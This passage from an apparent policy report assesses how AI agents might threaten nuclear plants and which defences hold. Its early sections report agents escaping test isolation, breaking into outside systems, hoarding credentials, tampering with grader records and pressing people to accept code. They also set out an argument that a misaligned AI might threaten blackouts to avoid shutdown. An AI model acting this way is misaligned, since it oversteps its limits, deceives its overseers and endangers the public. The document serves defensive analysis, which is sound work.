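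OpenAI had called its environment "highly isolated", but it was not air-gapped, because it had a connection for installing software. It more closely resembled a plant network behind a firewall, where an attacker may be able to get through using a permitted service. The Hugging Face incident is therefore good evidence against relying on a firewall that lets selected traffic through, but it does not show that an agent could reach a network with no outside connection.

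Anthropic's incidents resemble what Baylon and colleagues heard about nuclear sites, where the people in charge sometimes did not know that a connection existed. The agents did not have to break through any barrier, because the testers had described the system as isolated when it was not. The British case is not evidence of failed isolation, because the institute never tried to isolate the agents from the internet.

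Warning signs went unheeded at OpenAI, as they had at Hatch. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't realise how significant those signs were. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic had put an internal software service out of action. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off, OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm that exposed the wider intrusion.

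### How an ordinary task could lead to plant equipment

Suppose a power company asks an agent on its office network to restore a missing temperature graph. The agent might find that a firewall is blocking the data, treat the block as the fault and change the firewall rule. It might instead update an office computer, as the engineer at Hatch did, without knowing that the update will reset data on a control system.

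If a plant has a one-way gateway, the agent would need to persuade a person to carry a file across. The British incident makes this more plausible, because Mythos 5 tried to persuade people when it could not finish its task by permitted means. The attempt failed because people examined the code before accepting it.

An agent might also mistake real equipment for a simulation. Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' behaviour, because Claude had said it thought the targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that judgement after a closer analysis and instead blamed "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

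Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Nuclear plant operators train on simulators that closely copy a real control room, so an agent that had practised on one might find few obvious signs that it was now controlling a real pump.

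Plant work would normally lack some of the conditions behind these incidents. The testers had told the agents to attack something and had removed safeguards, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. However, agents can also be given impossible tasks outside tests. A maintenance agent could face one if it were told to update a controller that it had no permission to reach.

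### Has any agent had a harmful aim of its own?

So far, observers have seen AI agents cause harm while pursuing assigned tasks. The US Senate hearing on AI agent incidents in September 2026 was titled "Rogue AI", which suggests systems pursuing their own plans. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026), the president of METR, argued that policymakers need reliable information about what observers have actually seen.

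Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that the models had goals beyond the assigned task. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for unintended internet access and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. However, Anthropic was examining its own models, and a model's written reasoning can leave out things that affect its actions. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, so both organisations treat the possibility as worth investigating.

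The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify. OpenAI reported that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the "collective". This grew out of attempts to pass a test, but no person had given the agents this new goal. The incident shows that an agent's aims can drift during a long task, but not that the agents wanted to cause harm.

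### Why might an AI sabotage power supplies?

The argument concerns a misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended. Whatever it was trying to achieve, it would be less likely to succeed if people shut it down or retrained it. Those people need electricity for their computers and communications, so a power cut could slow them down, and the AI could bargain by threatening to cause one. A nuclear plant might seem especially useful for a threat because the public fears a release of radioactivity even when one is very unlikely.

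This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different aims can require the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. The July incidents support only part of this idea. The agents collected access for later use. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data also showed interest in tampering with records of their actions, but in the cases METR saw, they were trying to fool the grader, not people.

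AI systems need electricity too, so an AI that caused a blackout could shut itself down. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI with long-term plans would cause a wide, lasting blackout before it had its own power supply. It is a weaker reason to doubt an attack on a single plant, since the AI might run in a data centre that has backup generators or is on another grid. It also matters less for threats, which would cut off power only if the AI carried them out.

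The objection also assumes that an agent would protect itself. METR found that some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help other agents. Several crashed or ended their own runs as a result. Losing a test run is a much smaller loss than losing every copy of the model, but an agent focused on a narrow task might still give little weight to its own power supply.

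No agent in these incidents aimed at physical damage, but the tests rewarded agents for retrieving data and gave them no machinery to damage. The METR investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The incidents are therefore only weak evidence that an AI would refuse to carry out physical sabotage.

An AI system could also cause damage without intending to. The agents that overloaded OpenAI's software service were only trying to use it. On a plant network, a similar overload of traffic could stop pumps, as one did at Browns Ferry.

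The last objection is that a nuclear plant is a poor target. Losing one reactor would rarely cause a widespread blackout, and an AI trying to cut off electricity could instead look for exposed controllers at smaller power stations or attack the grid. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a research model that could not reach its assigned target scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one with basic security weaknesses, which fits this reasoning.

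This is a strong reason to expect a self-directed attacker to go elsewhere, unless it specifically wanted the fear that a nuclear threat would cause. But an AI that attacks as a step toward some other goal may not compare targets at all. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the fictional one in its task. An agent deployed at a nuclear plant would already be working there, so it would not have to choose the plant over easier targets.

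## What separates access to a plant's computers from physical harm?

An AI agent already deployed at a plant, or an intruder who has reached the plant network, still has to turn that access into damage. The possible outcomes range from copied files to a release of radioactivity, and more protections have to fail for the worse ones to happen. The table ranks the outcomes by physical harm.

| Outcome | Has a computer fault or attack caused it in nuclear power? | Comparable event at another kind of site or with another cause |
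|---|---|---|
| Stolen data | Yes, an attack (Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, 2014) | Common in every industry |
| Lost monitoring | Yes, a worm (Davis-Besse, 2003) | Ransomware at a US gas compression facility |
| Reactor shutdown and lost power | Yes, accidental faults (Browns Ferry, 2006, and Hatch, 2008) | Attacks on the Ukrainian grid, 2015 and 2016 |
| Damaged equipment | No confirmed case | Centrifuges at Natanz, German steel mill |
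| Damaged fuel | No known case | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| Release of radioactivity | No known case | Chernobyl, 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 |

No publicly known cyberattack has shut down a power reactor or caused worse harm to one. In 1992 a technician at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania deliberately put a virus into its industrial control system, saying he wanted to expose the plant's weaknesses. According to Baylon and colleagues, he did little harm, and the police arrested him.

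The middle rows are less certain than the bottom two. Power Magazine's *Exercise Proves Hacking a Threat to Nuclear Power Plants* reports that Robert Lee of Dragos believes nuclear cyber incidents are underreported because the US regulator requires reports only of those that affect functions such as safety and security. A company could also mistake sabotage of a pump for ordinary wear. Damaged fuel would be much harder to miss because it releases radioactive material into the coolant, which plants monitor.

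An attack could damage equipment. The magazine describes a Swedish exercise in which a simulated attack used a plant's own control systems to flood a cooling system.

The IAEA also grades cyber attacks by their effect on the plant. *An Effect-Centric Approach to Assessing the Risks of Cyber Attacks* (Choi, Gallagher and Harry, 2020) lists the three lowest levels. At the lowest, the plant stays within its normal operating limits. At the second, it leaves those limits in a way its designers expected to happen occasionally, without significant damage to safety equipment. The trip at Hatch fits this description. At the third, the attack causes an accident that the plant's safety systems are designed to handle.

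Neither ranking measures cost or public reaction. Baylon and colleagues expected that even a small cyber incident at a nuclear site would disproportionately affect public opinion and the industry's future.

### Why a trip is usually the safe result

A reactor trip stops the chain reaction, which produces nearly all of the heat in a running reactor. Designers make a trip the default response to trouble. In many pressurised-water reactors, the most common type, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the current stops for any reason, the rods fall in under their own weight. A cut wire or failed power supply therefore tends to cause a trip, and an intruder who disrupts equipment at random is likely to cause one too.

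The US Department of Homeland Security's *Nuclear Reactors, Materials, and Waste Sector Cyberdependencies* (2015) reached a similar conclusion by considering the plant's functions one at a time, with advice from Idaho National Laboratory, the NRC and the industry. The department expected operators to shut the plant down safely if they could no longer control the chain reaction or steam production. If they could no longer monitor the plant as a whole, they would probably shut it down once they noticed. False readings might trigger an automatic shutdown. A fault in the generating equipment could lead an operator to disconnect the plant from the grid, or could automatically trip the turbine or reactor.

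The department thought the grid could cope with losing one reactor in most circumstances, and that the worst likely result was rolling blackouts at times of peak demand. Losing several at once would be more serious. Nuclear plants usually supply a constant share of a country's electricity, and Baylon and colleagues warned that suddenly losing that share could make the grid unstable.

However, a trip doesn't stop all the heat. Splitting uranium atoms leaves behind unstable ones, which keep decaying and warming the fuel. Immediately after a trip, this decay heat is about 6% of the reactor's full output. It falls to roughly 1% after an hour and half a percent after a day. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, half a percent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour. If nothing replaces that water, the fuel eventually overheats and melts.

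Cooling after shutdown is also where the department's assessment is least reassuring. For most functions, it could cite shutting down the reactor as the safe response, but that doesn't help if the reactor is already shut down. The department wrote that if a cyber incident affected this cooling, operators would have to detect the problem and respond on their own. They would usually have more time as the decay heat fell. Used fuel in storage pools also needs cooling, although it produces much less heat.

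### What would still have to fail

To damage the fuel, an attacker would have to overcome protections that work in different ways. According to the Department of Homeland Security, US reactors must have at least two independent systems for each of three jobs: keeping the coolant inside its pipes and vessels, shutting the reactor down and keeping it safely shut down, and preventing a radioactive release above federal limits.

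Two systems are independent if a failure in one does not spread to the other. They are diverse if they work differently enough that one flaw is unlikely to disable both. Two identical pumps with separate power supplies are largely independent but not diverse, since the same manufacturing defect could stop both.

US design rules require both qualities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) quotes a requirement for two independent ways of controlling the chain reaction, based on different principles. One must use control rods, and the other commonly adds boron, which absorbs neutrons, to the water.

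Hardwired trips provide diversity almost by default. Choi and colleagues report that many older plants in Japan, Europe and the United States use digital equipment for ordinary control but have kept their analog safety systems. At such a plant, an intruder's methods for manipulating the digital controls would not work on the safety system's relays.

Choi and colleagues turn this idea into a score by rating each system in an attack's path from 0 (no digital parts) to 1 (entirely digital) and multiplying the ratings. At Davis-Besse, the consultant's computer, the firewall, the plant computer and the safety display each score 1, but the analog backup readout scores 0, so the product is 0.

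The score shows how much one backup of a different kind can help, but it overstates the benefit. The readout let operators see the reactor's condition but could not cool anything. A score of zero also leaves out the chance that the backup is broken or that nobody checks it.

Physical limits apply even without a backup system. In most water-cooled reactors, water slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons keep the chain reaction going. If the water overheats or boils away, the reaction weakens, whatever the control system commands. Pumps also have a maximum flow, and a spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure is high enough to overcome the spring.

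Choi and colleagues consider such physical limits potentially the strongest protection against a cyber attack, and rules for staff potentially the weakest, because people make mistakes. They also point out that physical limits are hard to add to an existing plant. New reactors offer a better opportunity. The NRC's June 2026 proposal would require applicants to consider safety and security together during design, so that engineering removes security problems where possible. The NRC expects this to be much cheaper than changing a finished plant.

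If the fuel is damaged anyway, the containment can still keep radioactivity from the public. At Three Mile Island, about half of the core melted, but the containment held nearly all of the radioactive material. Pipes pass through the containment, and valves have to close them off in an accident, so the NRC treats isolating the containment and keeping its structure intact as separate critical functions.

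Operators can start many of these protections by hand. The Department of Homeland Security described the automatic safety systems as supporting functions that people can perform themselves. For new digital safety systems, NRC policy calls for backup displays and manual controls in the control room that are unlikely to fail for the same reason as the main system. These need not be hardwired, so a manual control may still send its signal through a second, different computer.

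### When one flaw disables several systems

These protections are less reassuring if they can fail together. In a common-cause failure, several systems, usually identical ones, fail for the same reason. US regulators have worried about such failures since at least 1969, when they asked reactor manufacturers to look for them in their designs.

Extra copies do not solve the problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a trip system needs two of its four channels to work, and each channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. The system fails only if at least three channels fail, which has a chance of about 4 in a billion if they fail independently.

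Now suppose all four channels run the same program, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing an error that stops every copy in that situation. The chance of failure rises to about 1 in 100,000, which is 2,500 times higher than before. A fifth identical channel would hardly reduce it.

Older equipment also has common-cause failures, but it often gives more warning. Wyman and Johnson note in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that hardware failures from a shared cause are often spread over time. Staff who find one corroded relay can check the rest. Identical programs, however, can all fail at the same moment when they receive the same input.

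Testing can't rule this out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts that all but fairly simple digital systems are too complex to test fully. It also warns that an upgrade can connect functions that used to have separate equipment, or make them share a network, a controller or a power supply. The plant may then have as many safety functions as before but fewer independent ways of performing them.

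According to Choi and colleagues, the newest reactors rely entirely on digital control and safety equipment. The backup can still use different computers and software from the main system, but someone has to show that the two really are different.

Since May 2023, US policy has allowed applicants to use risk estimates to argue that a particular common-cause failure does not matter enough to need a diverse backup. This could spare a plant a costly second system that would add little safety. But the protection then depends on how good the risk estimate is, and estimates based on accidental failures may leave out deliberate ones.

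The NRC's guidance is about hidden design defects, but part of its method also applies to attacks. Reviewers assume that a digital system has failed and ask whether the plant could cope, and the answer may be the same whatever caused the failure. A backup is less dependable against an attack, however. Two programs from different suppliers are unlikely to contain the same mistake, but an intruder with access to both could tamper with each separately. An intruder can also choose when to cause a failure, while a hidden defect causes one only under certain conditions.

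Choi and colleagues argue that the incidents at Browns Ferry and Hatch gave the US industry "false confidence" that a cyber attack could interrupt power production but not damage the core. They think a deliberate attack could have had serious consequences as part of a campaign that also prevented the shutdown. The Triton attack has since shown that intruders can reach safety controllers, at least at a refinery.

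The Department of Homeland Security's 2015 assessment appears to contradict them. It found nothing to suggest that an attack through the internet could make a reactor malfunction and breach its containment. But it did not analyse complex attacks on several nuclear sites, and it looked at the effects on each kind of computer system separately. Its conclusion also relied on safeguards that keep outsiders away from critical equipment.

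Both positions can be right, because a single cyber incident will most likely end in a shutdown, while a coordinated attack on several protections could have worse effects. Choi and colleagues do not show that anyone could carry out such an attack, but the department's assessment does not rule it out. That assessment also predates AI agents, which could make it easier to attack several systems at once.

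### When operators cannot trust their instruments

Human operators are a useful backup only if they know what is happening. Partly because of misleading instruments, operators at Three Mile Island thought the reactor had too much water when it had too little, and they cut back the emergency cooling. That accident involved no tampering, but Stuxnet later showed that attackers can use malware to produce false readings.

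Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories tested how a crew would respond to false instrument readings (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019, *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*). They put two operators in a full-scale simulated control room at Idaho National Laboratory for three days and simulated faults of the kind that can lead to a severe accident. The instruments were accurate in two of the runs they analysed, while in four others some instruments falsely showed normal conditions. The operators did not know that the experiment was testing their response to false readings.

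The core had enough cooling in every run. The researchers had expected false readings to make the plant less safe, but found no sign that they did. The operators noticed that some readings did not fit what they had just done, and joked that one scenario could be a cyber attack. They said their job was to follow the procedures and stabilise the plant, and that working out the cause came later.

The result is encouraging but weak. The simulator's automatic safety systems also acted, so the operators did not keep the core cool by themselves. One crew and four runs with false readings are very little evidence. A crew that failed half the time would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding in all four runs.

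Some conditions made the task harder than it would be at a real plant. A normal crew has about five people, and the operators could not ask a colleague to go and look at the equipment. The runs are also hard to compare because the operators changed their approach during the week, from trying to diagnose each fault to just following the procedures.

Turner, Adams and Hendrickson, describing related Sandia research, judged existing operating and emergency procedures "likely inadequate" for targeted cyber attacks. This is compatible with the experiment, since a procedure that relies on operators comparing several readings can work well when a few are false but fail when most are.

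US operators are trained to check more than one indicator before they act, according to the Department of Homeland Security, and plants have non-digital ways to read the most important values. An attacker would have to falsify enough of these readings to make them consistent with each other. That gets easier if an upgrade sends them all through the same computers.

### When the grid fails

When a reactor trips, the plant stops generating electricity, so the pumps that remove decay heat normally run on power from the grid. If the grid also fails, standby generators start. Baylon and colleagues note that every nuclear plant has them.

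An attacker could cut off a nuclear plant's outside power by causing a blackout, without touching the plant's computers. A reactor that depended on the substations attacked in Ukraine would have lost its outside supply however well its own network was isolated. A wide blackout could also affect several reactors at once and make it harder to bring them fuel and spare parts.

Fukushima Daiichi shows what can happen when backup power fails as well. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The running reactors shut down automatically as intended and the standby generators started, but the tsunami that followed disabled most of the generators. Fuel melted in three reactors. More than 100,000 people within 20 kilometres had to leave their homes, and Germany ordered eight of its 17 reactors to close.

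Baylon and colleagues thought an attack on both a plant's outside power supply and its standby generators could have some of the same effects. But they said many other safety features would have to fail at the same time before a modern plant released significant radioactivity. A blackout alone only makes a plant rely on its backup power, which staff test regularly.

After Fukushima, the NRC required US plants to be able to keep the core cool indefinitely without power. This protection does not depend on what caused the blackout, so it helps against cyber attacks that nobody has foreseen. It would help less if the attackers had also interfered with the plant's own cooling equipment.

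### A worked example with invented numbers

The calculation below uses **invented numbers** to show how these barriers affect the risk. Each number is the chance that an attacker completes a step, given that they have completed the steps before it.

| Step or result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the office network | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Cross to the plant network | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Take control of equipment | 0.2 | 0.4 |
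| **Chance of an outage** (the three steps multiplied) | **0.006** | **0.108** |
| Defeat the safety systems | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Chance of serious harm** (all four steps multiplied) | **0.00006** | **0.00108** |

Out of 100,000 attempts without AI, 600 would cause an outage and 6 would cause serious harm. With AI, those numbers would rise 18-fold, to 10,800 and 108, because AI would make each of the first two steps three times as likely to succeed and the third step twice as likely. An outage would still be 100 times as likely as serious harm, because AI would not change the chance of success at the last step.

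In this result, most successful attacks end in an outage, but the danger of serious harm still increases 18-fold. That increase does not make serious harm likely, because it started from a very small number.

Suppose AI also helps attackers defeat the safety systems, raising the last number from 0.01 to 0.05. The chance of serious harm becomes 0.0054, which is 90 times the original figure, and outages are now only 20 times as likely as serious harm. AI is most likely to have this effect where the safety systems are digital and an attacker can reach them, and it could do little to a relay.

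The steps may also be connected. Suppose that at one plant in ten, the ordinary controls and the safety systems share software, so an attacker who takes over the controls has a 50% chance of defeating the safety systems. At the other nine plants the chance is still 1%. The average is then 5.9%, and the overall chance of serious harm with AI is about 0.0064, roughly six times the figure in the table. Most of that risk comes from the plants with shared software, which an industry-wide average would not show.

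Without AI, only skilled attackers might get as far as controlling equipment, and their skill would also help them against the safety systems. With AI, less skilled attackers might get that far but fail to defeat the safety systems. If so, outages would increase more than serious harm would.

Real values for these numbers are hard to find. Engineers usually estimate the risk of a nuclear accident from how often equipment has failed in the past, but attackers do not act at random. A Sandia report, *Nuclear Power Plant Cyber Security Discrete Dynamic Event Tree Analysis* (2017), notes that nobody had adapted these methods to cyber failures. The Sandia researchers connected a reactor accident simulator to an imitation of a plant's digital controls to study how the timing of cyber faults affects an accident.

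*Severe Accident Modeling for Cyber Scenarios*, by three other Sandia researchers, Cardoni, Denman and Wheeler, describes a model of a generic pressurised-water reactor that can follow an accident from when the core overheats to when radioactive material spreads outside the plant. Such a model can help estimate how much harm a given set of failures would cause, but it can't supply the most important number in the table, the probability that an attacker would cause those failures.

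## Which defences would have stopped the past incidents, and do they hold against AI?

The table below shows which precautions would have stopped the incidents at Davis-Besse, Hatch, Gundremmingen and Natanz, and the attacks on US water systems in July 2026. A plant's owner can check this even though they cannot calculate how likely an attack is.

The water attacks needed little preparation. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many of the controllers were connected directly to cellular modems without a firewall. The attackers changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, so staff could no longer monitor or control the equipment. In some cases they also disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports flooding and losses of water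 pressure.

| Measure | Davis-Besse, 2003 | Hatch, 2008 | Gundremmingen, 2016 | Natanz, from 2007 | US water systems, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full inventory of connections | Yes, if someone then cut or protected the contractor's line | No: technicians had found the link but not removed it | No: the malware probably came on a USB stick | No: people carried the malware in | Yes, if it covered modems fitted by suppliers |
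| One-way gateway | Yes: the worm could not have crossed from the office | Yes: the reset could not have travelled inward | No: a USB stick bypasses it | No: people carried the malware in | Yes, but it would also have blocked remote control |
| Control of removable media and laptops | No: the worm used a network | No: the reset used a network | Probably: both programs were years old | Partly: a scanner would have missed it, but a ban on contractors' laptops would have removed one carrier | No: the attackers used the internet |
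| Separate test system for updates | No: no update was involved | Probably, if it copied both linked computers | Unlikely: nothing suggests an update carried the malware | Unlikely: the sabotage code needed the real centrifuge layout | No: no update was involved |
| Monitoring of plant traffic | Partly: there were hours in which to react | Unlikely: the update was authorised | Partly: staff might have found it sooner | Partly: it might have shown the worm spreading | Partly: a login from an unknown address would stand out |
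| Practised manual operation | Reduced harm: an analog backup still worked | Reduced harm: operators steadied one backup system by hand | Not needed | Unlikely: the screens looked normal | Reduced harm: utilities ran equipment by hand |

These judgements benefit from hindsight and assume that staff would have applied each measure properly. No single measure would have stopped all five incidents. One-way gateways work against intrusions over a network, and media controls work against malware that people carry in, so a plant needs both.

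Some defences work only because attackers are slow, unskilled or few, and these will become less effective against AI as models improve.

### Finding every connection

An inventory lists every route into the plant network, including suppliers' lines, wireless equipment and modems. Staff compile it by checking records, tracing cables and scanning the company's internet addresses from outside.

Scans can miss connections. CISA (2026) warned on 30 July that the attackers were also reaching cellular modems that operators, suppliers or installers had fitted, and that these might not appear in any records or routine scans. A modem often has an address that belongs to the mobile company, so a utility that scans only its own addresses won't find it, and someone has to open the cabinets and look for it.

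An inventory of connections mainly takes the time of people who know the plant well, and they have to repeat it because a contractor can add a connection the following week. The inventory fails when nobody acts on it, as at Hatch, or when the people responsible for a connection never receive the warning, as at Davis-Besse.

Once staff remove a connection, no attacker can use it, however skilled. But a connection they overlook is safe only while few people are looking for it, and AI makes searching easier. The FBI and EPA noticed that outside suppliers had set up several victims' networks in similar ways. An attacker who works out how to enter one such network can reuse the method on the supplier's other customers.

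### Hardware barriers and software barriers

A one-way gateway's hardware has no inward path, so a faster or more capable AI model, or a thousand agents working at once, would get no further through it than a beginner.

The gateway makes updates less convenient for operators, because someone has to bring each one to the site. Most data transfers also require a reply, so the gateway needs extra software on each side to manage without one. The gateway fails when an attacker finds a way around it, such as a forgotten connection, a laptop or a helpful employee. AI could make it easier to get an employee's help by writing convincing messages to a technician.

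Many water utilities need to control distant pumps, which a one-way gateway would prevent. US agencies therefore recommend a "secure gateway", a computer that checks who is connecting and passes approved traffic in both directions. According to Paganini, CISA stressed that reducing exposure "does not mean disabling necessary remote access".

A secure gateway is much better than a controller that anyone on the internet can reach, but it relies on software and logins. Attackers got into the Polish wind and solar farms through a device of this general kind, and two AI models got through AISI's hardened office network in every completed run. A software barrier therefore depends partly on attackers lacking skill, although a well-maintained one still keeps many of them out.

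Some controllers have another hardware barrier, a physical key switch. The FBI and EPA advise leaving it in the "run" position except during updates. That position blocks changes to the stored program, and nobody can turn the key over a network. However, the switch would not stop an intruder at an operator's screen from using commands that the program already accepts.

### USB sticks, laptops and updates

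A plant can control removable media by issuing its own USB sticks, checking every file on a separate scanning computer, and keeping maintenance laptops on site so that contractors don't bring theirs. These rules slow down maintenance, which matters most during an outage, when each extra day costs the plant a day's electricity sales. Contractors also can't use their own tools.

Scanners mainly recognise malware that someone has already identified. By 2016, a scanner should have recognised both programs found at Gundremmingen, though it might have missed them if they infected the plant when they were new. Stuxnet was unknown when it reached Natanz, so a scanner was unlikely to recognise it.

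Malware scanning works best against attackers who reuse old code. AI weakens this defence because a model can write a new program for each target. A rule that only the plant's own laptops may connect to a controller works without recognising malware, but staff must follow it even when they are in a hurry.

A separate test system is a copy of the plant's equipment on which engineers try an update first. It is expensive because the plant has to buy a second set of controllers and keep it identical to the first, which is difficult when the equipment is old and spare parts are scarce. At Hatch, testing the update on a copy of the office computer alone would not have revealed the fault, which appeared only because that computer exchanged data with a control system.

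Test systems mainly protect against mistakes, including those made by an AI agent helping staff prepare updates. They are weaker against sabotage, since an attacker can write code that behaves normally until it reaches the real plant. Stuxnet's makers did this with great effort and inside knowledge. AI could reduce the effort, but an attacker would still need to know how the real plant differs from the test system.

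### Monitoring and the cost of false alarms

Monitoring equipment copies the traffic on the plant network and looks for unfamiliar devices or commands. Industrial traffic is repetitive, so unusual messages stand out more than they would on an office network. At Davis-Besse, hours passed between the first slowdown and the loss of the safety display, so an early alarm could have given staff time to disconnect the infected server.

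The 16-minute run in Booz Allen's factory suggests that an AI agent might not leave them that much time. Monitoring works best against slow attackers, unless the plant lets software respond on its own.

Software can also look for tampering in the plant's readings. In *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, which has a test loop that pumps hot liquid sodium through equipment like a sodium-cooled reactor's, but without radioactive material.

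The researchers used 30 days of recordings from 214 sensors and set points. They altered copies of the data to imitate 15 kinds of attack, each at five strengths, then tried four detection methods on each combination, making 300 tests. They scored the results by AUC, which measures how reliably a detector ranks attacked data as more suspicious than normal data. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

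| Detection method | What it looks for | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Change point detection | Sudden shifts in a reading's statistics | 0.785 |
| LSTM, a neural network for sequences | Departures from patterns learned over 25-minute stretches | 0.636 |
| Dependency violation | Broken relationships between sensors | 0.621 |
| Autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and rebuilds data | Readings it cannot rebuild accurately | 0.580 |

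The methods did well on readings that contradicted the laws of heat flow, with an average score of 0.903, but much worse, at 0.592, when the attack imitated slowly ageing sensors. They scored 0.643 on replayed old readings, which the early version of Stuxnet used. The paper describes a different attack as the easiest to detect, but the score for that attack was only 0.739, so the paper's summary is less reliable than its individual figures. Stronger attacks were not consistently easier to detect.

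Blakely and colleagues did not publish how many false alarms a plant would get at a given setting, but we can estimate this roughly if we assume that the suspicion scores for normal and attacked data form bell curves of equal width. A detector with an AUC of 0.785 that wrongly flags 1% of normal readings would then catch only about 11% of attacked ones. Checking every 30 seconds, as in the study, it would also raise about 29 false alarms a day.

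Staff have to investigate each alarm, and after dozens of false ones they may dismiss a real one. Shutting down the reactor for a false alarm costs much more than investigating it. In a 48-hour outage like the one at Hatch, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would lose 48,000 megawatt-hours of output, worth $2.4 million at an assumed price of $50 each. A needless shutdown also requires safety systems to operate, and they could fail.

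Blakely and colleagues suggest that scores between 0.75 and 0.85 are good enough for automated responses. That seems too optimistic, at least for responses that could interrupt a running reactor. Their data also came from one facility, and they altered recordings, so neither the control system nor the staff could react as they would in a real attack.

Researchers at KTH, a Swedish university, built an agent that does respond by itself. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes their imitation network of three supervisory computers, two controllers and two water tanks. The researchers attacked this network repeatedly over 14 days and trained the agent on the traffic. The agent's only input is six counts of network messages, which it uses to estimate how far an intruder has got. It can then do nothing, or restart one or more parts of the system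 with new passwords and addresses.

The best version did nearly as well as one that could see the network's full state. But it relied on a model of how the attacker behaves, and an AI attacker might behave differently. The researchers did not test other networks or kinds of attack, and they left operational safety for later work. At a nuclear plant, an unnecessary restart of a pump controller could cause the kind of shutdown the defence was supposed to prevent.

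### Running equipment by hand

The FBI and EPA advise utilities to practise running their equipment manually and to test their backups regularly. In the water attacks, the damage depended partly on whether staff could switch to manual control. Utilities have to maintain the hand controls, train people to use them and keep enough of those people on duty. This may be harder at new reactors with fewer staff.

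Manual operation holds up well against skilled attackers, because an AI model cannot stop someone from turning a valve by hand. But it fails if nobody realises something is wrong, as at Natanz, or if the "manual" switch sends its signal through a computer the attacker controls.

Manual recovery depends on there being few attackers when one crew looks after many sites. If AI let attackers strike hundreds of substations at once, there might not be enough crews to close the breakers by hand, as staff did in Ukraine. A reactor has its own crew on site, but it could wait longer for grid power to return.

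### Unpatched flaws and obscure equipment

Operators often cannot take industrial equipment offline to install a patch, so known flaws can go unfixed for years, according to Constantin's *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (2026). Forescout's test showed that a model can now do in hours much of the work of turning a published flaw into a working attack. This makes delay more dangerous than it was when few people could build such attacks. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* warns that AI is finding new flaws faster and faster while defenders already struggle to install existing patches.

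Obscure equipment also offers less and less protection, since an AI model can read a rare controller's manual as quickly as a common one's. Wiring and programs unique to one plant remain harder to attack, because an attacker must first steal the documents that describe them for a model to read.

The FBI and EPA recommend replacing or isolating devices once their manufacturers stop issuing patches. This advice applies to old digital equipment but not to relays, which have no software to patch.

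### AI on the defenders' side

In the summer of 2025, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) used Claude to rehearse attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes the work. The lab aimed to reproduce a known attack, see which steps the defences missed, improve the defences and run the attack again.

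PNNL's researchers gave Claude ready-made tools for acting on the network and described each attack in ordinary language. PNNL says that reconstructing an attack this way takes three hours instead of the usual weeks. If "weeks" means at least two 40-hour working weeks, that is more than 25 times faster. This speedup is an estimate, not a timed comparison with human experts, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product is useful.

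In one run, a tool for bypassing a Windows security feature failed, and Claude Sonnet 4 used another known method instead. This adaptability helped the rehearsal, but it would also help an attacker. Newer models have long since overtaken Claude Sonnet 4.

Faster rehearsals help most where testing is the slow part. They let defenders check a new firewall rule against dozens of attacks before installing it, but do not shorten the wait for a maintenance outage. Anthropic (2026) reported a similar limit in Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its most capable models. Participants found many flaws, but the company wrote that it had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently.

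### Help for utilities

Several programmes in 2026 offered tools and expertise to organisations that could not easily afford them:

- **State and local governments:** Anthropic offered up to $15 million in credits for using Claude, with up to $100,000 for each smaller government, StateScoop reported. Districts that provide power or water could also qualify.
- **Texas water utilities:** The White House began a six-month pilot that could expand nationally, according to Sabin (2026), in *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*. Abdullahi (2026), in *Project Watershed 250 Tests Texas Water Cyber Defenses*, lists free AI tools, simulated attacks and private-sector experts.
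- **Water, grid and local government defenders:** OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, with a six-month limit, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*.
- **Companies that protect industrial systems:** In October Anthropic offered its models, engineers and threat research to 11 security firms, consultancies and equipment makers.
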